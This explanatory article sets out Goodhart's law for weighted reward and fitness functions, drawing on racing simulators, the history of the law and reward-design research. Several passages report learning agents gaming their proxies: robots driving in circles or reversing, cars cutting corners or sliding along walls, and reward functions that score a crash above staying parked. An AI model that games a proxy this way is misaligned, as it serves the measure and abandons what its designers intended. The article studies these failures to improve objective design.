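# Goodhart's law in objectives with several terms: how a proxy such as raced distance can displace the intended goal

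## What are a proxy, a term and a weight?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once someone starts to optimise it. The law applies directly in machine learning, where a designer writes a score and a computer searches for whatever behaviour raises it.

Suppose a designer wants a simulated car to race well. A computer cannot use that goal directly, so the designer defines a score: one point for each metre the car covers, minus 200 points for each collision, minus 10 points for each second off the track. A search program then tries many ways of driving and keeps the ones that score highest.

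Racing well is the **intended goal**: what the designer wants to happen, whether or not anyone can measure it. A **proxy** is a measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the intended goal. The whole score fits that description, and so does distance taken alone, since distance supplies nearly all the points. Each measured component of the score (distance, collisions, seconds off the track) is a **term**, and the number that sets how much one unit of a term counts is its **weight**. Here the weights are +1, −200 and −10, so that

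total = (1 × metres) − (200 × collisions) − (10 × seconds off the track).

A weight means nothing without its unit. If the designer switched from metres to kilometres without changing the other numbers, the penalty for a collision would cancel the reward for driving 200 kilometres, rather than 200 metres.

The program searches over a set of policies. A **policy** is the rule the car's controller uses to choose its actions, such as how far to steer and how hard to brake at a given speed and distance from the edge of the road. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) defines a policy as a map from states to a probability distribution over actions, which allows the controller to act differently at different times in the same state.

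Two families of search method appear throughout the literature on racing, each with its own word for the score. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number it receives at every step, and the **reward function** is the rule that produces this number. For the example car, the reward at each step would be the metres gained since the last step, minus 200 if the car has just hit something and minus a small amount if it is off the road. The sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, is called the return, though many algorithms, including the one that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones. An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of controllers. It scores each one after a complete trial, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. The rule that produces this score is the **fitness function**.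 In *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing*, for instance, fitness is how far along the track a controller has driven the car after 500 time steps, measured as the number of marked points it has reached in the correct order plus its progress towards the next one.

**Optimisation pressure** is how hard the search pushes the proxy up. A designer who compares a million controllers, or trains a single controller for weeks, applies far more of it than a designer who compares ten.

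### Where the distance reading comes from

Much of the racing research uses The Open Racing Car Simulator, or TORCS, a free program with realistic physics in which computer-controlled drivers race one another. In *TORCS* (2015), the simulator's developers, Wymann, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, counted more than 300 research papers that used it. Researchers still use it. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) trains a driver in TORCS with a reward that includes penalties for leaving the track, damaging the car and making too little progress.

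*Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes an add-on, made for an international competition, that sends each driving program a list of sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. One reading, distRaced, is the distance in metres the car has covered since the race began. Another is the damage to the car so far, and a third is the car's position across the road, where a value below −1 or above +1 means the car has left the track. Someone scoring a car can therefore choose three readings and multiply each by a weight. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) builds its fitness function from similar measurements: distance raced, steps spent off the track and whether the car went into a tailspin.

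Convenience is only one reason to use distance as a proxy. Wymann and colleagues note that a score could measure the real aim of racing directly, as the probability of winning or the expected finishing position, but would then be very sparse and so difficult to optimise. A beginner who crashes at the first bend and one who crashes at the fifth both lose the race, so a score that records only wins gives both zero, and the search has no basis for favouring the one who got further. Distance gives that driver a higher score.

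Raced distance is also a better proxy than it may sound. In *raceengine.cpp*, TORCS multiplies the number of completed laps by the length of the track and adds the car's position along the current lap. Weaving from side to side adds nothing, and a car that reverses over the start line loses the lap it had gained. Raced distance is therefore close to what driving researchers call progress, which is movement along the course in the right direction. TORCS also uses it to rank the cars during the race.

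The reading doesn't show how the car got there. According to a comment in the same file, the simulator can cancel a lap time after the car touches a wall because hitting the wall allows much faster laps on some tracks.

### Two drivers and one total

Let two invented drivers each race alone for five minutes under the example score.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Raced distance | 12,000 m | 14,000 m |
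| Collisions | 0 | 6 |
| Time off the track | 0 s | 20 s |
| Points for distance | 12,000 | 14,000 |
| Points lost for collisions | 0 | 1,200 |
| Points lost for leaving the track | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 12,000 | 12,600 |

The designer wanted a car that races well and would pick A without hesitation. The search picks B because it compares only the two totals, and B's total of 12,600 doesn't show that the car had six collisions. The penalties were applied exactly as written. They subtracted 1,400 points from B's score, but the driving that incurred them earned B 2,000 extra points.

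The weights in a sum of this kind set how much of any one term the search will trade for another. With weights of 1 and 200, the search will accept one more collision whenever it brings more than 200 extra metres, whether that collision is the first or the thousandth. The designer may have thought of the collision term as a prohibition, but enough extra distance can outweigh any finite penalty.

The order of these two drivers flips when the penalty per collision exceeds 300 points. At exactly 300 their totals are equal, so 300 metres per collision is the indifference point for this pair. Raising the weight to 400 puts A ahead of B, but not ahead of a third driver who also covers 14,000 metres and spends 20 seconds off the track but has only four collisions, for a total of 12,200.

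Comparing pairs like this is also a practical test. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that people are bad at giving numerical scores to whole drives and much better at saying which of two drives they prefer. They therefore check whether a score G agrees with such judgements, meaning that drive X is worse than drive Y exactly when G(X) < G(Y). They applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. Of the ten papers they examined closely, nine gave enough information to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. The ten were an arbitrary selection from a survey of nineteen, so the proportion is only weak evidence of how common the error is, but a few minutes of arithmetic would have caught it.

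*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a classification by Pan and colleagues, which divides the ways an objective can rank behaviours wrongly into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. The example score is misweighted if it has all the right terms but the penalty for a collision is too small. It has an ontological error if a term measures something other than what the designer had in mind, such as distance instead of skill. It has a scope error if it covers too small a part of the world or too short a time, such as one lap of a fifty-lap race.

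A wrong ranking does harm only when the search is strong enough to find B. If the search has tried only ten clumsy controllers, the one that gets furthest is probably also the best driver, because the others leave the track at the first corner. When the search does find B, the result is the **Goodhart effect**, in which the intended goal stops improving, or gets worse, because the search is optimising a proxy for it. When a learning system gains reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

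There is a formal version, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes over from Laidlaw and colleagues. Write $r$ for the reward that would express what the designer really wants and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect under $r$, let $\pi_{ref}$ be some reference policy, such as the driver one had before optimisation began, and let $\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}$ be the policy that does best on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if

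$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{ref}).$$

Under this definition, perfect success on the proxy leaves the designer worse off than the reference driver did. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward to begin with, which a sensible person might have chosen. It is narrower than the Goodhart effect defined above, which also includes the milder case where the intended goal levels off while the proxy keeps rising.

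### Three failures that look alike

If the car ends up in a ditch, the designer cannot tell from the crash alone what went wrong. The objective may rank behaviours wrongly, as with drivers A and B, and only this failure produces the Goodhart effect. Alternatively, the objective may be sound, but either the search got stuck before it found good driving or the car learned something in training that does not carry over to new conditions.

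Searches often get stuck in TORCS. Lillicrap and colleagues rewarded their car for its speed along the track and subtracted a point for collisions. With the same reward, algorithm and settings, some training runs produced a driver that could complete a circuit and others never learned a sensible policy. Over five runs the average score was about −393, while the best was about 1,840. The competent drivers correctly scored high and the hopeless ones low, so at this level of skill the fault lay with the search. These runs don't show whether the same reward would also rank two good drivers correctly. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the same algorithm could not reliably learn to complete a lap on two harder tracks, Ruudskogen and Alpine-2.

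*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of learned behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. The researchers trained a program to run through video-game obstacle courses and collect a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In training, however, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, as it had learned to do. Changing the reward would not have helped, because it was already correct, but placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal.

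Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from a loss of ability. Their program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view of the scene upside down, it lost its ability, got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that always took the wrong order, the program showed goal misgeneralisation. It still moved skilfully past every obstacle, but it kept following the guide despite repeated penalties.

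Langosco and colleagues also use "proxy", but for something the program has learned by itself, such as "move right", rather than something the designer chose to measure, which is the sense defined earlier. The two are easy to confuse because each matches the intended goal for a while and then stops matching it.

The scores usually show which failure has occurred. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the observed bad behaviour just enough to remove what is bad, then calculating the total score for both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the objective is at fault, and more training will make the behaviour worse. If the corrected version scores higher but the program failed to find it in training, the search is at fault. If the program behaved well in training but its score collapses in a new setting, as it did with the misplaced coin, it learned the wrong lesson. A Goodhart effect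 is hard to notice from the score alone, because the score looks excellent.

In practice, fixing one of these failures can cause another. A car that is only beginning to learn hits things constantly, so if the penalty for collisions is large, the search may settle on a policy that never leaves the start line. Lowering the penalty enough to prevent this can make the objective rank crashing above staying parked. Knox and colleagues propose either starting the search from a policy that can already drive tolerably, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it in stages as the driving improves, until it reaches the value the designer believes is right.

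## Where does Goodhart's law come from, and what does it claim?

In 1956, nineteen years before Goodhart's law had a name, V. F. Ridgway published *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a short paper on what happens when an organisation judges its staff by numbers. He dealt separately with single measures, several measures used side by side, and composites, which are weighted sums of several measures, like the example score for the racing car.

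### Ridgway on single, multiple and composite measures

*Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, Martin's summary for accountants of Ridgway's paper, lists the paper's examples of single measures. A public employment service judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they hurried through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. A law-enforcement agency gave its investigators a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of each month, they picked quick, easy cases and left harder and more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers who wanted to set monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance.

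The factory example is the most similar to the racing car, and it is a scope error as defined earlier. The factory's output figures were accurate, as was driver B's distance reading. But a machine keeps running for a while after a missed service, so the damage appeared only after the month being measured.

In 1954 Peter Drucker, a writer on management, recommended measuring eight things, among them productivity, profitability, workers' attitudes and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that a manager with eight measures and no rule for combining them has to guess whether extra effort on one will improve the overall result or do greater harm elsewhere. Each manager therefore makes up their own weights. A standard reinforcement-learning program can't choose its own weights, so the designer has to set them all before training starts.

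A composite measure makes the weights explicit, which Ridgway saw as an advantage. When figures are reported separately, someone under pressure to improve one may put less effort into another. A composite lowers their score for doing so, as the example score deducts points each time the car collides.

Ridgway did not think composites solved the problem, though. The American Institute of Management used one to rank the managements of corporations. He mentioned no ill effects, but as Martin points out, the Institute was scoring other people's companies from outside. The Air Force also used a composite, and Ridgway reported tension, conflicts of role and value, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication there. Adjusting the weights would probably not have fixed these problems unless the score also included things like morale and honest reporting, which are hard to measure.

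The weights can also go out of date. The set of notes *Quantifying performance using multiple measurements* credits Ridgway with the point that the right way to scale and add measures can change with time and place. For example, a collision penalty that suits a practice session may be wrong for the last lap of a final.

Psych Safety reports in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* that Ridgway warned that staff are likely to treat even a figure collected purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. This doesn't apply to a car's controller in a simulator, because the distance reading changes the driving only if the designer puts it in the score or uses it to choose between controllers.

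Ridgway drew on cases without comparison groups, so his evidence shows that each kind of measure can fail but not how often. He accepted that measures were useful and asked for more research into their effects on behaviour.

### British money in the 1970s

Goodhart's version came from central banking. He worked at the Bank of England, where economists hoped to use a statistical relation between the quantity of money and nominal income. Money here means cash plus a defined set of bank deposits, and nominal income is the country's total income in current prices. If the two move together reliably, a central bank can influence incomes, and through them inflation, by controlling the growth of money.

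*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett examined the relation in 1970 and found it quite stable. British policy relied on it even when the official limit applied to credit instead of money. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* explains that the assurance such a limit offered depended in practice on a workably stable relation between money and income.

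In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management called competition and credit control. In his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), Goodhart described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart later described the wider pattern in a first-person account, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries began to set targets for money. Each tended to pick the definition of money that had so far had the most stable relation with nominal income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. An oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions that the central banks had chosen as targets.

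Charles Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant the line as a humorous throwaway and based it on what he called limited empirical observation.

Goodhart's account does not address one weakness in the evidence. If a central bank compares several definitions of money and picks the one with the best record, that record probably owes something to luck. The luck is unlikely to last, so the chosen definition's performance will tend to drop the most even if nobody tries to control it. (This is one of four mechanisms in a later classification of Goodhart effects.) The pattern Goodhart noticed fits his explanation, but it would also appear to some extent without any pressure.

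An invented case shows how control could break the relation. Suppose people keep money in ordinary deposits because they plan to spend it, so deposits and spending rise together. The central bank then restricts the growth of deposits. Banks offer a new kind of account that falls outside the official definition of money, and customers move their money there. Measured money grows more slowly, but spending continues as before.

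The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the general argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes his statement of it. He argued that an economic model fitted to past data summarises the decisions people made as the best response to the conditions they faced, including government policy. A change of policy therefore changes those decisions, and with them the relations in the model.

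The same reasoning applies to a racing score. Among ordinary drivers, raced distance correlates with skill partly because they brake for corners and keep away from walls. Optimizing for distance changes how the car drives, and need not preserve the habits that made distance a good measure of skill.

Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of the Lucas critique and went somewhat further. Lucas considered how people subject to a policy adjust to it. Goodhart added that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it. To do so, they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate.

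Taken literally, the law is too strong. Unintended Consequences repeats a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more often had less communicable disease. Governments then promoted hand-washing through laws for food workers and lessons in schools, and the correlation survived because washing removes germs whatever the reason for it. Control is most likely to break a correlation when the measure is only a sign of the outcome, or when people can raise the measure without doing what helps. If governments had paid restaurants for each hand-wash they recorded, the records might well have stopped predicting disease.

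Goodhart said only that regularities "tend" to collapse, which leaves room for exceptions. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes a firmer version from the 1984 reprint, in which the regularity "will collapse". The hand-washing case refutes only the firmer version.

### Indicators, rewards and examinations

Other writers reached similar conclusions about schools, offices and universities. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. His example in 1976 was the school achievement test. He wrote that such tests may well be good indicators of general achievement under normal teaching, but when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and also distort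 education.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in 1975. One of his examples was a university that hopes its professors will teach well but rewards them for research and publications. The professors sensibly spend their time on research. This can happen without anyone falsifying a number or believing that publications measure teaching. Economists later built formal models of incentives for workers with several tasks.

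The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and called it seemingly inescapable. Strathern cited him in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities, and reworded the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By then, the tendency Goodhart described had become a rule without exceptions, and it no longer referred to statistics.

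Strathern traced the practice of setting numerical targets to Cambridge, where a 1792 proposal called for examiners to mark every answer with a number. In the passages that Unintended Consequences quotes, she also made a narrower claim than her famous sentence suggests. She wrote that the more good examination results become an expectation, the less well they distinguish one student from another. This can happen without cheating or neglect. If every student works hard and gets the same grade, the grade no longer shows who is best, even though they may all have learned more.

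A racing car could show any of these failures. Suppose that the ordinary drivers who cover the most distance are also the best. If a search for controllers that cover more distance produces some for which this is no longer true, a statistical relation has broken down, as it did for the central banks. If a controller finds a bug that adds metres while the car stands still, the indicator has become corrupt, which was one of Campbell's concerns. If the reading is accurate but the controller has gained distance by driving less carefully around other cars, effort has moved from one part of the job to another, as Kerr and Ridgway described. Driver B diverts effort and weakens the relation between distance and skill, but its reading is correct, so a better distance sensor would stop the bug without changing driver B's score.

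These differences bear on the dispute over who had the idea first. In *There ought to be a law!* (2018), Jeffery Rodamar argued that Campbell probably came before Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. Jerome Ravetz also wrote about the problem before the Sydney conference. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), he discussed how people can game a system with complex or subtle goals, pursuing their own aims at the expense of the task, though he did not state a law. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), Manheim credits Campbell and Goodhart with noticing the problem independently.

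Rodamar's case is good for the claim that using an indicator corrupts it, but weaker for Goodhart's specific observation that an estimated relation between two economic quantities fails when a government relies on it. Ridgway described the diversion of effort before any of the others, and he was also the one who considered what happens when an organisation adds several measures together.

### Goodhart on machine learning

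Goodhart returned to the subject with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They studied a program that learns from unmanipulated data, then makes predictions about people who know how it works and can alter their data at a cost.

Imagine a lender that scores applicants on one characteristic, such as the balance in their current account, and gives $\beta$ points for each unit of it. An applicant can inflate the characteristic by an amount $m$, at a cost of $\tfrac{k}{2}m^2$, where a larger $k$ makes manipulation more expensive. If each point is worth one unit of money to the applicant, the net gain is

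$$\beta m - \tfrac{k}{2}m^2,$$

which is greatest at $m = \beta/k$. The applicant's score then rises by $\beta m = \beta^2/k$ although they are no more likely to repay. Doubling the weight $\beta$ doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error in the score.

With several characteristics and the same $k$ for each, the errors add up to the sum of the squared weights divided by $k$. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, already penalises the sum of squared weights, though its purpose is to stop a model from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart used this connection to show how the choice of penalty affects the bias from manipulation. They also proposed a correction in which the statistician works out how people would respond to each candidate set of weights, alters the training data accordingly, and then checks how well those weights predict.

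This is Lucas's argument in a form that a computer can use, because the fitting procedure accounts for the reaction in advance. The procedure depends on knowing how difficult manipulation is. A lender might estimate that from past applicants, but the designer of a racing score seldom knows beforehand how easily a controller can gain metres by scraping a wall.

### When does optimising a proxy do harm?

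The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where simplified metrics replace complex values, and argues that this is a problem because the metrics distort what people care about. For example, someone who cares about health may start to care about their step count instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks distortion doesn't explain it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and people still make good use of proxies when the real thing is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

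In a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually requires reducing another. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts, and score higher.

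Neth's own example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is $x + y$, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best possible state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also 4.25. If the world started with 3 of each, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, despite the loss of all beauty.

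The result about omitted features therefore doesn't show by itself that optimising a proxy is harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a mathematical condition, compactness, to establish the harm. Neth finds the condition too weak in one respect, because it guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and the floor of zero in the second version of the example prevents that. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

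He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Given the result about omitted features, the state that scores highest on the proxy then cannot be one of the best. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state in which that feature hits its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the start with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance.

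Neth measures the damage in two corresponding ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap in true utility between the best possible state and the one reached by maximising the proxy, here about 2.4. Finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than that. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state reached by maximising the proxy, which is 1.75 for the start with 3 of each and −0.25 for the other. A positive actual loss involves the same comparison as the earlier formal definition of a hackable proxy, with the starting state in place of the reference policy.

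Nguyen could reply that value capture changes the values themselves, whereas Neth keeps true utility fixed and asks how much of it the world ends up with. A person who has stopped caring about health and cares only about steps may have lost something even if their health never suffers. Neth's account leaves out that loss unless it is already one of the features of true utility. This reply matters for people but much less for a racing controller, because the controller had no richer aim to lose.

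A second objection is that Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It stipulates that the world would be worse if a certain omitted feature fell to its minimum, and the earlier result shows that optimisation takes it there. The argument is valid, but the difficulty lies in deciding whether the condition holds in a given case. Neth argues that the condition is plausible because the present state of things is usually somewhat balanced. He also acknowledges that his results concern only the long run, so a proxy may improve matters for some time first. His most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when true utility starts to fall. Someone would have to notice the fall, and he concedes that its effects may be delayed or hard to distinguish from those of other causes.

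Another assumption of the model is that the optimiser can use any resources it frees by reducing an omitted feature to increase a counted one. In racing this is only partly true. Braking less for corners gains metres, up to a point, and so does leaving less room for other cars. But a car that drives into a wall at full speed covers no more distance, so a score for distance alone still gives the controller a reason to avoid wrecking the car, though not to avoid a scrape that doesn't slow it down.

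## How can a car or robot cover more distance without doing the task better?

"Distance" can refer to several measurements, and a car can raise each of them without racing any better. A program can add up the length of the path the car has driven, or its forward speed over time, which gives nearly the same result. It can project the car's position onto the centre line of the track and measure progress along that line, as TORCS does. It can also count the checkpoints the car passes in a fixed order, or measure how much closer the car has come, in a straight line, to a goal.

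A car that drives in a circle with a radius of 10 m at 8 m/s for five minutes covers 2,400 m. It scores as highly on path length or forward speed as a car that drives 2,400 m down the road in the same time. But its position along the centre line only moves back and forth over about 20 m, returning to the same point each lap, and it never reaches the next checkpoint. If the score is for approaching a goal, a full lap earns nothing when moving away loses as many points as moving closer gains. If moving away loses no points, the car gains points on every lap.

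### Path length and forward speed

Loiacono and colleagues list speedX, the car's speed along its own long axis, among the sensor readings for TORCS. A car driving in circles on the grass at 100 km/h has the same speedX as one driving down the straight at 100 km/h. The usual remedy is to multiply speedX by the cosine of the angle between the car and the track. Driving across the track then scores zero, driving the wrong way loses points, and the gains and losses around a circle cancel.

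A careless version of this remedy opens a new loophole. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot-training software Isaac Lab, trains small wheeled robots to drive in whatever direction a command gives. The reward is forward speed multiplied by a measure of how well the robot's heading matches the command. If the command points behind the robot and the robot reverses towards it, both numbers are negative and their product is positive. The robots therefore learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. The tutorial says this may be acceptable, and it is unless the designer wants the robots to drive front first.

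Circling occurs outside simulators too. In the project log *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist describes training a real robot to steer from a single camera while a separate controller held its speed constant. The robot first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have done forever. The builder called this correct given the problem as stated, and added a penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. That penalty would also discourage a robot from following a long bend when it needed to. This is one person's account of one robot.

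A designer can reward the wrong behaviour by choosing the wrong one of two similar measurements. The TORCS sensors include both distRaced, the distance the car has raced, and distFromStart, its distance from the start line along the track. TORCS lines the cars up just behind the start line, so a car that has not moved already has a distFromStart of almost a full lap. The value drops to near zero when the car crosses the line. A score based on the final value of distFromStart would therefore favour a car that stayed on the grid.

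### Progress along the centre line

Most work on racing now uses progress along a reference line as the objective. At each step, the program finds the point on the line closest to the car and measures how far that point has moved. The point can still move further than the car drives.

If the centre line of a right-angled bend has a radius of 50 m, it is about 78.5 m long. A car that stays 5 m inside the centre line drives only 70.7 m and still gets credit for 78.5 m. Racing drivers take the inside of a bend partly for this reason, and it makes sense for a progress score to reward this. However, the car's position is still projected onto the centre line when it leaves the road, so a car that cuts 15 m inside the line, over the grass, drives 55 m for the same credit. Whether the car gains time this way depends on how much the grass slows it, which is determined by the simulator's physics and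 not by the score.

TORCS has race rules against corner cutting. A car cuts a corner when its centre of gravity is more than 0.7 car widths beyond the track on the inside of a turn. If the rule is switched on, the time for that lap doesn't count. In a race, the program can also add penalty time, which increases with the car's speed and the depth of the cut. Neither rule changes the raced distance, so a fitness function that uses only distRaced still credits the car with the distance it gained by cutting the corner.

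A car can also gain distance by sliding along the outer wall of a bend, which turns the car without the speed lost to braking. The comment on the TORCS rule against wall hits gives Alpine-2 as an example of a track where this helps. Ordinarily the damage would add up and eventually take the car out of the race. But Loiacono and colleagues advise researchers who run very long experiments to turn damage off, because it makes the scores noisier and can end a run early. That is sensible for the search, but it also removes one of the natural penalties for hitting walls.

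The designers of agents for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport have handled both problems. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) wanted the lowest possible lap time. Lap time can be measured only once a lap, so they rewarded progress along the centre line instead. While the car touched a wall, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of its speed. The penalty for scraping a wall at 200 km/h was therefore four times the penalty at 100 km/h, which makes sense if the agent might otherwise use the wall instead of the brakes to slow down. The trained agent beat the fastest lap in a set of more than 50,000 human players.

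That agent drove alone, but its successor, GT Sophy, raced against other cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described it in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Progress remained the main reward, but the agent earned none while it was off the course, which weakened the incentive to cut corners. The designers also penalised touching walls and hitting other cars, and rewarded overtaking. Progress had been nearly sufficient for a fast lap on an empty track, but not for racing, where a car can gain metres by pushing a rival out of the way.

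An evolved driver can also lap fast without winning races. *Evolving a TORCS Modular Fuzzy Driver Using Genetic Algorithms* (Salem, Mora and colleagues, 2018) describes a driver intended eventually to win races. It chose a target speed and steering angle by fuzzy logic, which uses graded conditions such as "fairly close to the bend" instead of sharp thresholds. An evolutionary algorithm tuned those conditions under two different fitness functions. The researchers tested the evolved drivers alone and in races against other TORCS drivers, and report very good results, mainly on tracks with many turns, where the original driver had struggled. So a score other than winning can produce a competitive racer. The races were the important test, because a driver can do well alone and badly in traffic, and the fitness value from a solo run would not reveal this.

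### Progress against other rewards

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared a progress reward directly with its rivals. They simulated a car one-tenth of full size on a simple track called Porto. A conventional program steered the car along a precalculated line, and a neural network learned to adjust the steering so as to avoid obstacles. Every version of the network received +1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. The versions differed only in what they earned along the way:

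- nothing;
- progress, scaled so that a whole lap was worth 0.5;
- speed in the direction of a reference line, minus a small penalty for distance from that line;
- a penalty for steering.

They tried both the centre line and the minimum-curvature line for progress and for speed along a line. The minimum-curvature line is the path round the track that bends least, and it is usually close to the fastest. They then ran each trained network for 1,000 laps with obstacles placed at random.

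| Reward along the way | Lap time, no obstacles | Lap time, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, minimum-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed along centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed along minimum-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Penalty for steering | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

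With obstacles, the reward for progress along the centre line cut the average lap time by 1.1 seconds but raised failed laps from about 2 to about 42 in 1,000. A designer might accept that trade-off in a race but would refuse it on a public road. The trade-off was unnecessary, since the reward for speed along the centre line gave even faster laps with only about 1 failure in 1,000. Evans and colleagues preferred the reward for speed along the minimum-curvature line, which gave the fastest laps and the most crashes of any reward they tried.

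The steering penalty failed differently. The network kept its steering small at each moment, but it stayed in the middle of the track and took a long way round the corners. A designer might expect the penalty to lead the car to the path that bends least, which is nearly the fastest. The network was still faster than the one with no reward along the way, so the penalty helped, though less than any of the other proxies. All these results come from a single track, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand for high completion rates. Other weights could easily close a gap of a few tenths of a second between two rewards.

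### Fast driving that no driver would recognise

A car can also make excellent progress, without crashes or shortcuts, and still fail at its intended task. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, wanted a simulated driver with which racing engineers could test changes to a car's suspension or aerodynamics. A fast lap is of little use for that purpose if the driver exploits the simulator or handles the controls as no professional would, because the engineers would be tuning the car for a driver unlike any real one.

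They rewarded progress along a reference line taken from professional drivers' laps, and ended an episode with a penalty if the car left the track, spun or went too slowly. They also rewarded the car for staying near the professionals' line. The training program adjusted the weight of this second reward automatically, raising it when the car's level of imitation fell below a minimum they had set and lowering it when the level was above that minimum.

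On their main test track, the car trained on progress without the imitation reward lapped in 67.21 seconds on average and strayed 0.77 m from the reference line. The car with the minimum level of imitation lapped in 66.23 seconds and strayed 0.29 m. A third car, with a fixed weight on a simpler imitation reward, was between the two at 66.96 seconds and 0.45 m. As their lap times improved during training, the progress-only and fixed-weight cars drove less like the professionals. The designers wanted both speed and realism, so this is a Goodhart effect in the sense defined earlier.

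The car rewarded only for progress was also the slowest, so the results don't show that rewarding progress increases speed by sacrificing realism. Faster laps were possible under its reward, but the search didn't find them. The successful version also judged its actions using a short-range prediction of the car's path, so its extra speed can't be attributed to imitation alone. Departing from a professional's line is sometimes an improvement. At two places on the track, the human driver lifted off the accelerator before braking, while the trained car stayed on it and gained time.

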